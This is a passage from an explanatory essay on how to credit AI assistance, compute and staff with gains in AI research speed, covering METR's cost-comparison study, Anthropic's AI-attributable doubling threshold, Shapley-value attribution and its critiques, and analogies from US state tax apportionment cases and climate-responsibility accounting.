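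GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He would have rejected, for example, a change that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target accuracy.

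METR then asked what people would have achieved with the same money. It interviewed two of the most successful contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind every record. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes a person very roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same progress, and below it the agent would make more. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

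In this removal test, the developer spends the AI's budget on people instead. At $2,500 per 1%, the $10,000 would produce an improvement of about 4%, compared with 1.5% from Opus 4.8. So AI's contribution in the full run is about minus 2.5 percentage points, even though the agent's improvement was real. If the developer put nothing in the agent's place, its contribution would be the whole 1.5%.

The result depends heavily on what human work costs:

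| Cost of a 1% improvement by people | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it is probably underestimating human effort, because it couldn't count the hours people spent on earlier papers or on chatting about ideas. If a 1% improvement really costs $10,000, Opus 4.8 beats people over the whole run. METR's setup was also wasteful, because the agents had constant access to their chips. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have changed the horizons dramatically.

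The study covers only agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. It also leaves out several newer models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* mentions Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. The modest gains are therefore weak evidence of how much AI adds to research at a company today, but the results would be sensitive to the price of human work with any model.

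### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic already uses a kind of removal test in its safety policy. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, "for reasons related to the automation of AI R&D". In a passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic judges that AI has not come close to causing "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" in the company's overall pace of progress.

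The word "attributable" matters because, as Anthropic explains in the Mythos Preview system card, more staff, better tools or more compute can also speed up progress, and it doesn't want any of these to trigger the threshold. It wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The relevant comparison is therefore between the pace with AI and the pace without it, at the same level of compute. In Kwa's example these are 5.09 and 2.55, so the developer has only just reached a doubling, although its research is five times as fast as it used to be.

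For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first checked whether progress had sped up. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen date. Improvement after that date was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on the date chosen. The error bars are large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the new model well.

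Anthropic reasons that if this check had found no acceleration, AI could hardly have caused any. That is usually sensible, but it could fail if something else was slowing research down. If ideas had become so hard to find that the pace would have halved without AI, AI could double that reduced pace and the graph would show no change.

Since the check did find an acceleration, Anthropic had to explain why AI didn't cause it. It gives four reasons:

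- It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- Whatever AI did contribute to building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the acceleration can't tell us how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research.
- An uplift of 4 doesn't make progress 4 times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale.
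- When employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, the contribution usually turned out to be smaller than they first thought, or the model had carried out a person's plan.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, as Anthropic says, but it can't publish the details because they would reveal its research. Asking researchers who made an advance also tells us about credit rather than what the company would have lost without AI. A researcher can truthfully say that an idea was hers even if AI wrote the code for the twenty experiments that led to it. To measure the loss, one would have to ask when she would have made the advance if she had written that code herself.

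Anthropic acknowledges a bias in its follow-up on employees' claims. It checked the cases in which people thought the AI had done something impressive, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

Another explanation comes from an outside commentator, who guesses in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that much of the jump came from a bigger or better initial training run. In that case, compute may deserve a good part of the credit. But the commentator didn't have reliable figures for Anthropic's compute, and the post's estimate is about what the long-term trend would predict.

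In the end Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's everyday experience. They had used Mythos Preview extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It reached the same conclusion about the later Claude Opus 5, whose research abilities it considers comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5.

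### How much uplift a doubling needs

Kwa tried to work out what a doubling would mean for individual researchers. With Greenblatt's weights, and compute held at its current level, AI multiplies the pace by

(uplift)^0.55

Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), which is the 3.52 of the running example. Kwa's estimate of 2.83, inferred from Anthropic's code output, would make progress 1.77 times as fast. He thinks an uplift of 3.5 basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding, so the test might not trigger until quite late.

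Anthropic gets a very different answer. It estimates that a doubling would need an uplift roughly ten times what its staff report, or about 40. Kwa notes that the company hasn't published its method. We can still see what its answer implies by trying different exponents for labour:

| Exponent | Uplift needed to double the pace | Speed-up from an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.6-fold |
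| 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.19 | about 40 | 1.3-fold |

With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, an uplift of 4 would already put Anthropic over the threshold. The company avoids that conclusion either by discounting what its staff say or by giving labour a much smaller weight. Its statement that a doubling needs about ten times the observed uplift fits an exponent of around 0.19, which is below the lowest value Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible.

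Anthropic might instead give labour the same weight as Greenblatt but think researchers and compute are harder to substitute for each other. If σ is about 0.47, a labour weight of 0.55 also means the company needs an uplift of about 40 to double its pace. An uplift of 4 then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

These two explanations imply the same uplift for a doubling today, but different effects when Anthropic buys more chips. With an exponent of 0.19 and σ equal to 1, AI help with an uplift of 4 makes research 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, however much compute there is. With σ at 0.47, eight times the compute would relieve the bottleneck, and the same AI help would make research 3.2 times as fast. Anthropic would then cross its threshold for AI-attributable acceleration without improving its AI.

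## Averaging over every order with the Shapley value

In Kwa's example, the shares that counterfactual removal assigns to AI and compute add up to 138% of the gain. Crediting each input with what it adds by itself accounts for only 62%. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule whose shares always add up to 100%.

An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. In Kwa's example, AI adds 1.00 or 2.54 to the pace, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 1.77, or 43% of the gain. Compute adds 1.55 or 3.10, which averages to 2.32, or 57%. In the experiment with old and new SAT solvers, the better solvers get 55% of the credit by this method and the better computer gets 45%.

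Shapley considered players who earn something together and have to divide it. Here the inputs are the players, and the gain is their earnings.

### The formula, and a third input

Let g(S) be the gain in the pace of research when only the inputs in some set S have changed. With n inputs, AI's Shapley value is the sum, over every set S that doesn't include AI, of

[s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [g(S with AI) − g(S)]

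where s is the number of inputs in S, and 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. The difference g(S with AI) − g(S) is what AI adds when the inputs in S are already in place. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before AI. There are s! ways to arrange the inputs before AI, (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after it, and n! orders altogether.

Suppose Kwa's developer also doubles its headcount. Its effective labour is then 7.04, twice the staff with an uplift of 3.52, and its pace is 7.04^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 7.46. The gain is 6.46, and there are six orders:

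| Order of arrival | AI adds | Staff add | Compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, staff, compute | 1.00 | 0.93 | 4.53 |
| AI, compute, staff | 1.00 | 2.36 | 3.10 |
| Staff, AI, compute | 1.46 | 0.46 | 4.53 |
| Staff, compute, AI | 3.72 | 0.46 | 2.27 |
| Compute, AI, staff | 2.54 | 2.36 | 1.55 |
| Compute, staff, AI | 3.72 | 1.18 | 1.55 |
| **Average** | **2.24** | **1.29** | **2.92** |
| **Share of the gain** | **35%** | **20%** | **45%** |

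AI's share has fallen from 43% to 35%, although the models are the same. AI's contribution has risen from 1.77 to 2.24 because twice as many people use it, but the total gain has grown faster.

The calculation needs the pace under every combination of inputs, which means 8 paces for three inputs, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. A developer observes only two of these and has to estimate the rest, so any uncertainty about σ also makes the Shapley value uncertain.

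### Where the equal division comes from

The case for the Shapley value rests on a theorem. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics sets out the conditions that Shapley used, which later writers usually present as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the parts add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal parts.
- Dummy: an input that never changes anything gets nothing.
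- Additivity: if a gain is the sum of two smaller gains, an input's part of it is the sum of its parts of those two.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all of them.

The proof is short enough to follow in the example with three inputs. One can break the gain of 6.46 into seven pieces, each of which appears only when certain inputs are present:

| Piece | Size |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 1.00 |
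| Staff alone | 0.46 |
| Compute alone | 1.55 |
| Interaction of AI and staff | 0.46 |
| Interaction of AI and compute | 1.55 |
| Interaction of staff and compute | 0.72 |
| Interaction of all three | 0.72 |

(The repeated numbers aren't a mistake. AI help almost exactly doubles the pace, so its interaction with anything is about as large as what that thing adds by itself.)

Take the interaction of AI and compute, worth 1.55. Staff make no difference to this piece, so by the dummy axiom they get none of it. AI and compute are interchangeable in it, since neither produces any of it without the other. By symmetry they get equal parts, and by efficiency those parts add up to 1.55, so each gets half. The same reasoning splits the interaction of all three inputs into thirds. Additivity then lets us add up AI's parts of the seven pieces:

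1.00 + 0.46/2 + 1.55/2 + 0.72/3 = 2.24

This equals the average over the six orders. Any gain breaks into such pieces in exactly one way, so the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

The Shapley value splits the interaction between AI and compute equally because its symmetry axiom requires it. Nothing the developer could measure would help determine whether each deserves half. The split would still be equal if the compute had cost a hundred times as much as the AI help, or if the AI help had taken ten years to develop and the compute a week to order.

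An influential earlier paper had claimed that one could drop symmetry from another list of axioms for the Shapley value, because the remaining axioms implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample using the product of three numbers that all rise from 0 to 1. If one always raises the numbers in the same order, the last one gets all the credit. This rule meets every remaining axiom on the list, but it differs from the Shapley value, which gives each number a third.

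The same is true of the four axioms above. Always counting AI first gives it a share of 24%, and always counting it last gives it 62%, but either rule breaks only the symmetry axiom.

### Chips and electricity

If AI help and compute are perfect complements (σ = 0), the whole gain comes from their interaction, and each gets half. But compute requires both chips and electricity. If these are listed separately, there is no gain until AI help, chips and electricity are all present, so each gets a third. AI's share falls from a half to a third because the list changed. With n perfect complements, each gets 1/n, so listing cooling equipment separately too would cut AI's share to a quarter.

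Less extreme values of σ reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. In the table below, chips and electricity are useless without each other, and σ describes how easily compute as a whole replaces labour. All other numbers are Kwa's.

| σ | AI's share with compute as one input | AI's share with chips and electricity listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 37% | 34% |
| 1 | 43% | 37% |
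| 0.5 | 50% | 39% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% |

(Where σ is above 0, the shares with compute as one input are within a percentage point of those on the scales that remove the interaction. That agreement disappears when the list gets longer.)

Listing parts of the AI help separately instead raises AI's share. With perfect complements, a developer that lists better models and the chips that run them as two inputs credits AI with two thirds of the gain. At σ = 1, if better models account for a factor of 1.6 in the uplift and their chips for 2.2, AI's combined share rises only from 43% to 44%, because the models and the chips are each useful without the other.

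An input that adds nothing new can also change the shares. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show this for machine learning in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Analysts in that field use the Shapley value to divide a model's prediction among its features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. The paper takes a model with two features and adds a third that always equals one of them, which changes the shares even though the predictions stay the same.

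The two interchangeable coding assistants from the removal test have the same effect. Compute comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders, up from half when there is only one assistant, so compute's average contribution rises. The assistants' combined share is 37%, down from 43% with one assistant.

Two identical assistants seem to be one input, as do chips and electricity, but many other cases are less clear. For example, it isn't obvious whether research scientists and research engineers are one input or two. Kumar and colleagues make the same complaint about related features, and note that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers because they used different lists of features.

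### A range instead of a point

Game theorists have a less demanding test for a division than Shapley's axioms. A division is in the core if every group of players gets at least what it could earn on its own, so no group has a reason to leave.

Chips can't leave, but the test still makes sense for inputs. A group of inputs should get at least the credit it would have earned if only those inputs had changed. In Kwa's example, AI must get at least 1.00 and compute at least 1.55. Since the gain is 4.09, AI can get at most 2.54. The core therefore contains every division that gives AI between 24% and 62% of the gain.

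Those two limits are AI's first-in and last-in shares, as they always are when each input adds more the more of the others are in place. Under that condition, the split from every order of counting passes the test, and so does any average of those splits. The Shapley value is therefore in the core, but so are infinitely many other divisions. With headcount doubled as well, AI's share can be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

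When inputs are substitutes, the core can be empty. Suppose the developer gets its two interchangeable coding assistants and nothing else changes. Either assistant alone would add 1.00, and both together would also add 1.00. A division in the core must give each assistant at least 1.00, but there is only 1.00 to divide. The Shapley value still gives an answer, 0.50 each, which is a point in its favour.

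The range also depends on treating each improvement as indivisible. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, studied games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Under certain assumptions, the core contains only one division, which is the game's value. One assumption is that a group with half of every kind of player earns exactly half of the total.

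Kwa's developer just misses this condition. Half of the AI improvement and half of the compute improvement would give it an effective labour of 2.26 and compute of 4.5, which raises the pace by 2.08, slightly more than half of the full 4.09. If both improvements could be divided into tiny parts, each half of the combined improvement would have to be credited with at least 2.08, and no division of 4.09 could do that. The core would be empty instead of running from 24% to 62%.

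### Other ways to average

Someone who accepts averaging but doesn't want to split the gain in half can use one of several variants. Each needs some information or judgement that the ordinary Shapley value doesn't.

A weighted Shapley value divides each interaction in proportion to the weights assigned to the inputs. If AI's weight is twice that of compute, AI gets two thirds of the interaction and 50% of the gain. Weights proportional to Kwa's exponents, 0.55 and 0.45, give AI 45% of the gain. Other weights can give AI any share between 24% and 62%, so this variant is useful only if there is an independent reason for choosing particular weights.

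The Owen value assumes that the inputs belong to known groups, and averages only over orders in which members of a group arrive one after another. Grouping chips and electricity brings AI's share back to 43% in Kwa's example, however finely one divides the group. But someone has to choose the groups, and the choice affects AI's share. When headcount doubles too, AI gets 34% if it is grouped with the staff, and 37% if the staff are grouped with the compute.

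Asymmetric Shapley values leave out some orders. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal to count causes before their effects, so that a cause gets the credit for anything that only passes on its influence. This works for inputs that duplicate each other, because whichever comes first gets all the credit. With complements, however, coming first lowers an input's share. If AI products earned the money for the new chips, AI is a cause of the chips and comes first, which gives it 24%, the lowest share it gets in any order.

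The ordinary Shapley value adds the whole 8-fold increase in compute in one step. Because inputs come in quantities, the Aumann–Shapley method can instead divide every improvement into tiny pieces. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players, and we can apply this to a developer by treating each piece as a player. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that when we average over all orders, nearly every order mixes the pieces thoroughly, so the inputs in effect grow together along a straight line from their old levels to their new ones.

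In Kwa's example, this method gives AI 45% of the gain, close to the ordinary 43%. It assumes that each input grows by a fixed amount every month. If each grew by a fixed percentage instead, AI's share would be 42.5%.

At σ = 0, the pace of research is the smaller of effective labour and compute. As both grow along the straight line, labour is always the smaller, so the extra compute never speeds research up. The Aumann–Shapley method therefore credits AI with 100% of the gain, while the ordinary Shapley value credits it with 50%. Both answers are defensible. Labour was the bottleneck the whole way, which supports 100%, but the AI help would have added nothing without new compute, which supports 50%.

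This disagreement matters for the claim that the Shapley value is unique. Sundararajan and Najmi note that when inputs come in quantities, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, so choosing among them requires further axioms. The Aumann–Shapley method is the only one that also satisfies proportionality (and a technical condition about units). Proportionality requires that if output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and both start at zero, they receive credit in proportion to their amounts. For example, if output is the cube of 5 + 1, or 216, the Aumann–Shapley method credits the inputs with 180 and 36, while the ordinary Shapley value credits them with 170 and 46. The ordinary value satisfies a different extra axiom, that an input's credit should never fall when there is more of that input. No method satisfies both of these axioms along with the others, though both sound reasonable.

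### Published splits of past progress

Researchers have used the Shapley value to divide AI progress among compute, data and algorithms. None of the splits below includes AI assistance as a separate input, so any help that AI gave is counted under the other categories, mostly algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, examined models that classify the photographs in a standard test called ImageNet. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, its data and its year of publication. The year stands for algorithms. If newer models do better with the same compute and data, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu saw that each factor's share depended on the order in which they replaced old values with new ones, so they averaged over all six orders:

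| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the neural network boom, came before the others. Algorithms mattered most in the early years. Measuring accuracy on a logarithmic scale changed the shares by only a point or two.

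Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, similarly analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Their Shapley split attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling (bigger models and more data) and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

The same paper also gives a different answer. Between 2014 and 2023, physical training compute grew about a million-fold (about 20 doublings), and better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about another 22,000 (14.4 doublings). Compute therefore accounts for 58% of the doublings in effective compute, which Ho and colleagues describe as "slightly under two-thirds".

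Much of the difference comes from which models they compare. The calculation with effective compute follows average trends over nine years, and takes the growth of physical compute from an earlier study. The Shapley split compares particular pairs of models, such as these:

| From | To | Bigger models | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data | Total for scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
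| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 95% |

The fitted model is the same in both rows. At the estimated rate of one doubling every 8.4 months, algorithms improved by almost six doublings in the four years between the recurrent network and the LSTM. They improved by only one or two in the year between the Transformer and GPT-2, while GPT-2 was much bigger than the Transformer and learned from far more text. Algorithms will get a low share in a period when developers buy lots of chips, even if algorithms are improving as fast as ever.

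The shares also depend on how progress is measured. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, one part of a model's error shrinks with more parameters, and another part shrinks with more data. Their estimates imply that doubling the parameters cuts the first part by 4.6%, while doubling the data cuts the second by 2.7%. Effective compute counts the two doublings equally. Because the measured algorithmic progress works almost entirely like extra data, its share is smaller when progress is measured in perplexity than in effective compute.

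This explanation depends on rather weak estimates. The fitted rates for saving parameters and for saving data are not statistically significant separately, although the combined rate is. Ho and colleagues also warn that the effects of algorithms and scale are hard to separate because both improved at the same time. Their formula assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which later ablation experiments contradict.

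The newest models in the two papers date from 2022 and 2023, when AI did little of the work of building other AI.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used more recent data, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. To find out whether the leading companies have techniques that others lack, they ran a regression that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer.

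Their Shapley split attributes 32% of the variation in scores to compute and about 14% to the developer, and leaves 47% unexplained. The split divides the differences among models, many of which came out at the same time, so the 32% is not compute's share of recent progress. Suppose every developer's algorithms improved tenfold in a year, and someone compared only models from the end of that year. All the models would have the improvement, so it would explain none of the differences among them, even if it had caused most of the year's progress. The split also depends on which models are included, and compute's part rises to 45% among major developers only.

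Mertens and colleagues divide an actual gain in a separate calculation. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data's early period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last one. The score rose from 30% to 85% after a correction for guessing, or by 2.5 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Their regression attributes the rise to four things:

- more compute, +2.9
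- algorithmic progress shared by all developers, +0.7
- the developer's own techniques, +0.3
- everything specific to the model, −1.3

These parts add up, apart from rounding, because the regression assumes no interaction on this scale. The order of counting therefore doesn't matter, and the Shapley value isn't needed. Compute gets more than 100% of the credit because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

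The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and the sample leaves out reasoning models, which also use a lot of compute when they answer. If an AI system had helped invent a better training method in this period, the regression would have counted the benefit as shared progress, as one developer's technique, or as something specific to the model. No calculation could recover AI's part from those totals.

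### Criticisms of the Shapley value

Most criticism of the Shapley value comes from machine learning, where it became popular as a way to explain predictions. Only some of that criticism applies to capability gains.

Kumar and colleagues object to the additivity axiom, which a game theory textbook they quote calls "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Adding two unrelated games together often means nothing, so it is odd for the rule for one game to depend on their sum. Neyman (1989) partly answers this objection in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, which proves that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when applied only to the game in question, the smaller games in which some players are absent, and sums and differences of these. For a developer, the smaller games are cases such as "only AI help and staff could change", which at least all concern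 the same research.

Kumar and colleagues also show that if output is a product and every input starts at an average of zero, the Shapley value gives each of d inputs 1/d of the credit, whatever its size. In Mill's example, five and six each get 15 of the 30 if both numbers start from zero. This result doesn't apply to Kwa's developer, because its inputs start at 1, so each can add something without the other.

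Another complaint is that a Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of any particular action. In Kwa's example, AI's Shapley share is 43%, but banning AI help would lose 62% of the gain, and allowing it while blocking the new compute would keep 24%. No decision about AI help produces 43%. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based explanations, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready for release. A rule-maker could easily mistake AI's 43% share for the slowdown to expect from a ban.

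*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the Shapley value misleads partly because it averages over combinations that shouldn't count. A developer's list can produce such combinations too. If it lists new models and the chips that run them separately, the chips arrive before the models in half of the orders. One could assume that the chips would then run the old models, but this guess about something that never happened would affect the final share as much as any real measurement.

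*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature of a prediction can get more credit than a relevant one. This is less of a problem for a capability gain. Explanations of predictions often average over values the missing features might have had, which can give credit to a feature the model never uses. A developer can instead set each missing input to its level at the first date, as in all the calculations above. Sundararajan and Najmi study this version, which they call Baseline Shapley, and find that an input that never affects the result always gets zero credit.

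They still think the variety of versions makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" in practice. People cite the theorem to justify their numbers, but each applies it to a different function and gets a different result. The same could happen with capability gains. The theorem gives a single division only after someone has chosen the list of inputs, the starting date, the measure of progress and the production function. Two developers could disagree about all of these and both truthfully say they had used the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

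The rule's defenders can point out that different ideas of fairness lead to it. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, reach it by fixing the removal test. They give every combination of inputs a score, chosen so that the drops in score from removing each input separately add up to exactly what the combination produces. Only one set of scores meets this condition. In Kwa's example, the scores are 1.00 for AI alone, 1.55 for compute alone and 3.32 for both. Removing the AI from the pair lowers the score by 1.77, and removing the compute lowers it by 2.32. These drops are the inputs' Shapley values.

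In 1980, the economist Roger Myerson found another way to derive the Shapley value. It is the only division of the whole gain in which removing either input always lowers the other's credit by the same amount. Here, removing compute lowers AI's credit from 1.77 to 1.00, and removing AI lowers compute's from 2.32 to 1.55, a drop of 0.77 in both cases.

This is a good argument for people who have to share a payment, since no one can complain that another has more to gain from the partnership. It is weaker for AI help and chips, because inputs don't have to agree to a division before they can be used together. The Shapley value is still useful as a neutral convention. If a developer and a regulator have already agreed on the list, the baseline, the measure and the production function, they can use it to calculate the same number without arguing about which input came first.

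## How law divides other jointly produced results

Taxing a company that operates in several places raises the same problem as crediting AI with a capability gain. Suppose a company makes animal feed in Illinois and sells some of it in Iowa. It needs both the factory and the Iowa customers to earn anything from those sales. Asking how much of the profit came from Iowa is therefore much like Mill's question about the scissors, but Iowa still has to set a tax. American states have taxed such companies for more than a century, and judges have had to decide which ways of dividing the profit are acceptable.

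### Profits earned across state lines

Most states long used the same formula:

share of profit a state taxes = (its share of payroll + its share of property + its share of sales) / 3

A company with 30% of its payroll, 10% of its property and 20% of its sales in a state would pay tax there on 20% of its profit.

States use the formula for only some income. Iowa first took out income with an obvious location, such as rent, which belongs to the state where the building stands, and then used the formula to divide what was left. In the terms used for capability gains, Iowa set aside the separable part and divided the rest by convention.

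A state also has to show that the company is a "unitary business", whose parts help each other in ways that nobody can measure precisely. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Container Corporation of America v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983) concerned a maker of paperboard packaging with 20 subsidiaries in Latin America and Europe. The subsidiaries bought only about 1% of their materials from the parent, but the parent held or guaranteed about half of their long-term debt and advised several of them on matters such as engineering and insurance. The Court let California treat them all as one business, because a unitary business requires a flow of value between its parts, which need not be a flow of goods.

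The feed company is Moorman Manufacturing, which made its feed in Illinois. It had over 500 salesmen and six warehouses in Iowa, and made about 20% of its sales in Iowa. Iowa's formula counted only sales, while Moorman wanted to use the three-factor formula that nearly every other state used. For 1968, Iowa's formula assigned the state 21.9% of Moorman's income, for a tax of $121,363. The three-factor formula assigned it 14.1%, for a tax of $81,466.

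In *Moorman Manufacturing Co. v. Bair* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Iowa's formula by six votes to three. The majority said that neither formula is meant to identify where a profit was actually earned, and that both are rough approximations. Moorman argued that its Illinois factory must have earned at least some of the profit on Iowa sales. The majority replied that the company hadn't proved this, and that the factory might have made almost no profit while the Iowa sales force earned nearly all of it.

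That reply seems a little unfair, since it's hard to see what would count as proof. An accountant could split the profit between the factory and the sales force only by choosing a price at which the factory "sells" to the sales force, and the split would depend on that price. Even Justice Powell, who dissented, agreed that a precise or wholly logical answer is impossible.

### Two lawful formulas

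Powell's dissent includes an example that shows how much the choice of formula matters. Two companies each earn $1 million and make half of their sales in Iowa and half in Illinois. One has all its staff and property in Iowa, and the other has all of them in Illinois. Converted into shares of profit, his figures are:

| Formulas in use | Company | Iowa taxes | Illinois taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
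| Both states count only sales | Iowa company | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| | Illinois company | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both states use three factors | Iowa company | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| | Illinois company | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Iowa counts only sales, Illinois uses three factors | Iowa company | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| | Illinois company | 50% | 83% | 133% |

Both formulas are lawful, but Iowa's share of the Iowa company's profit is 50% under one and 83% under the other. Other lists of factors give other shares. For example, Colorado let companies choose a formula with only property and sales, which would give the home state 75%.

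When the two states use different formulas, the Illinois company pays tax on a third more than it earned, while its Iowa competitor pays on a third less. Powell compared this to a tariff on goods made outside Iowa. The U.S. Supreme Court majority didn't dispute that such overlaps can happen, but to rule them out, it would have had to write a tax code for the whole country. States disagree even about whether a sale takes place where the goods end up, where they started, or where the sales office is. The majority thought Congress should settle such questions.

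The Court does check each formula by itself, using two tests it described in the packaging case. A formula is internally consistent if all the states could use it without taxing more than the whole profit in total. Both formulas in Powell's example pass this test. Counterfactual removal would fail it, since its shares add up to 138% in Kwa's example even though everyone uses the same method. A formula is externally consistent if its factors reflect a reasonable sense of how the business makes money.

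A company can still escape a formula that passes both tests, but it has to show by "clear and cogent evidence" that the result is out of all proportion to its business in the state. Three of the cases the justices discussed show how far a result can go:

- Connecticut taxed 47% of the income of Underwood, a typewriter company, which claimed that 97% of its profits came from transactions elsewhere. Underwood lost.
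- California's method attributed about 14% more of the packaging company's income to the state than the company's own method did. The company lost.
- North Carolina taxed between 66% and 85% of the income of a company called Hans Rees' Sons. Separate accounts, which settled every doubt in the state's favour, gave North Carolina at most 21.7%. The company won.

### What critics said about the formulas

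The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the three-factor formula even though it called the equal weights "essentially arbitrary" and admitted that payroll, property and sales leave out other things that help produce income. Its reason was that separate accounts seemed no more accurate and are easier to manipulate. The same defence would work for the Shapley value's equal split of an interaction, since nobody can show that the equal split is right or that another is better.

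The packaging company mainly complained that payroll measures what workers cost rather than what they contribute. Wages were much lower in Latin America than in California, so the formula credited the Latin American factories with too little income. Powell, dissenting again, noted that Latin America had over 27% of the company's worldwide income according to the company's separate accounts. But it had under 6% of the wages, about 20% of the property and under 14% of the sales, so the formula gave it only about 13% of the income. Latin American governments had already taxed all of the income in the separate accounts, and California and other places could now tax over half of it again.

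The majority answered that Californian staff may have contributed indirectly to every box made abroad. That is possible, but the same argument would support almost any division.

Formulas also change how people behave. Building a factory raises a company's tax in a three-factor state, because its share of property and payroll there increases, but not in a sales-only state. In 1978 Justice Blackmun called sales-only formulas relics and warned that the Moorman decision would encourage other states to go back to them. Atkins, in *Important Tax Cases*, reports that at least eight states considered doing so in 2005. Legislators hoped to attract factories and jobs, and didn't claim to have learned anything new about where profits come from.

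### Blame for a warmer climate

In 1997, during the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed requiring developed countries to cut their emissions in proportion to their responsibility for global warming. Enting writes in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change* that the proposal appealed partly because one formula could apply to every country, and so could bring in developing countries as they grew.

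The proposal required each country's share of the warming, which has no unique value because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat than the one before. A standard approximation for the extra heat is 5.35 × ln(C/280) watts per square metre, where C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million and 280 is its pre-industrial level.

Suppose one country raises the concentration from 280 to 490, and a second country later raises it to 560. The first has added three quarters of the carbon dioxide. If we ignore delays in the climate, several reasonable methods divide the extra heat like this:

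| Method | Early emitter | Late emitter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each country's emissions in turn | 68% | 19% | 87% |
| Marginal: effect per tonne of a tiny change, times the country's tonnes | 54% | 18% | 72% |
| The same, scaled up to 100% | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Proportional to emissions | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Add the emissions in the order they happened | 81% | 19% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 74% | 26% | 100% |

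The removal shares add up to less than 100% here because emissions partly substitute for each other, like the two interchangeable coding assistants.

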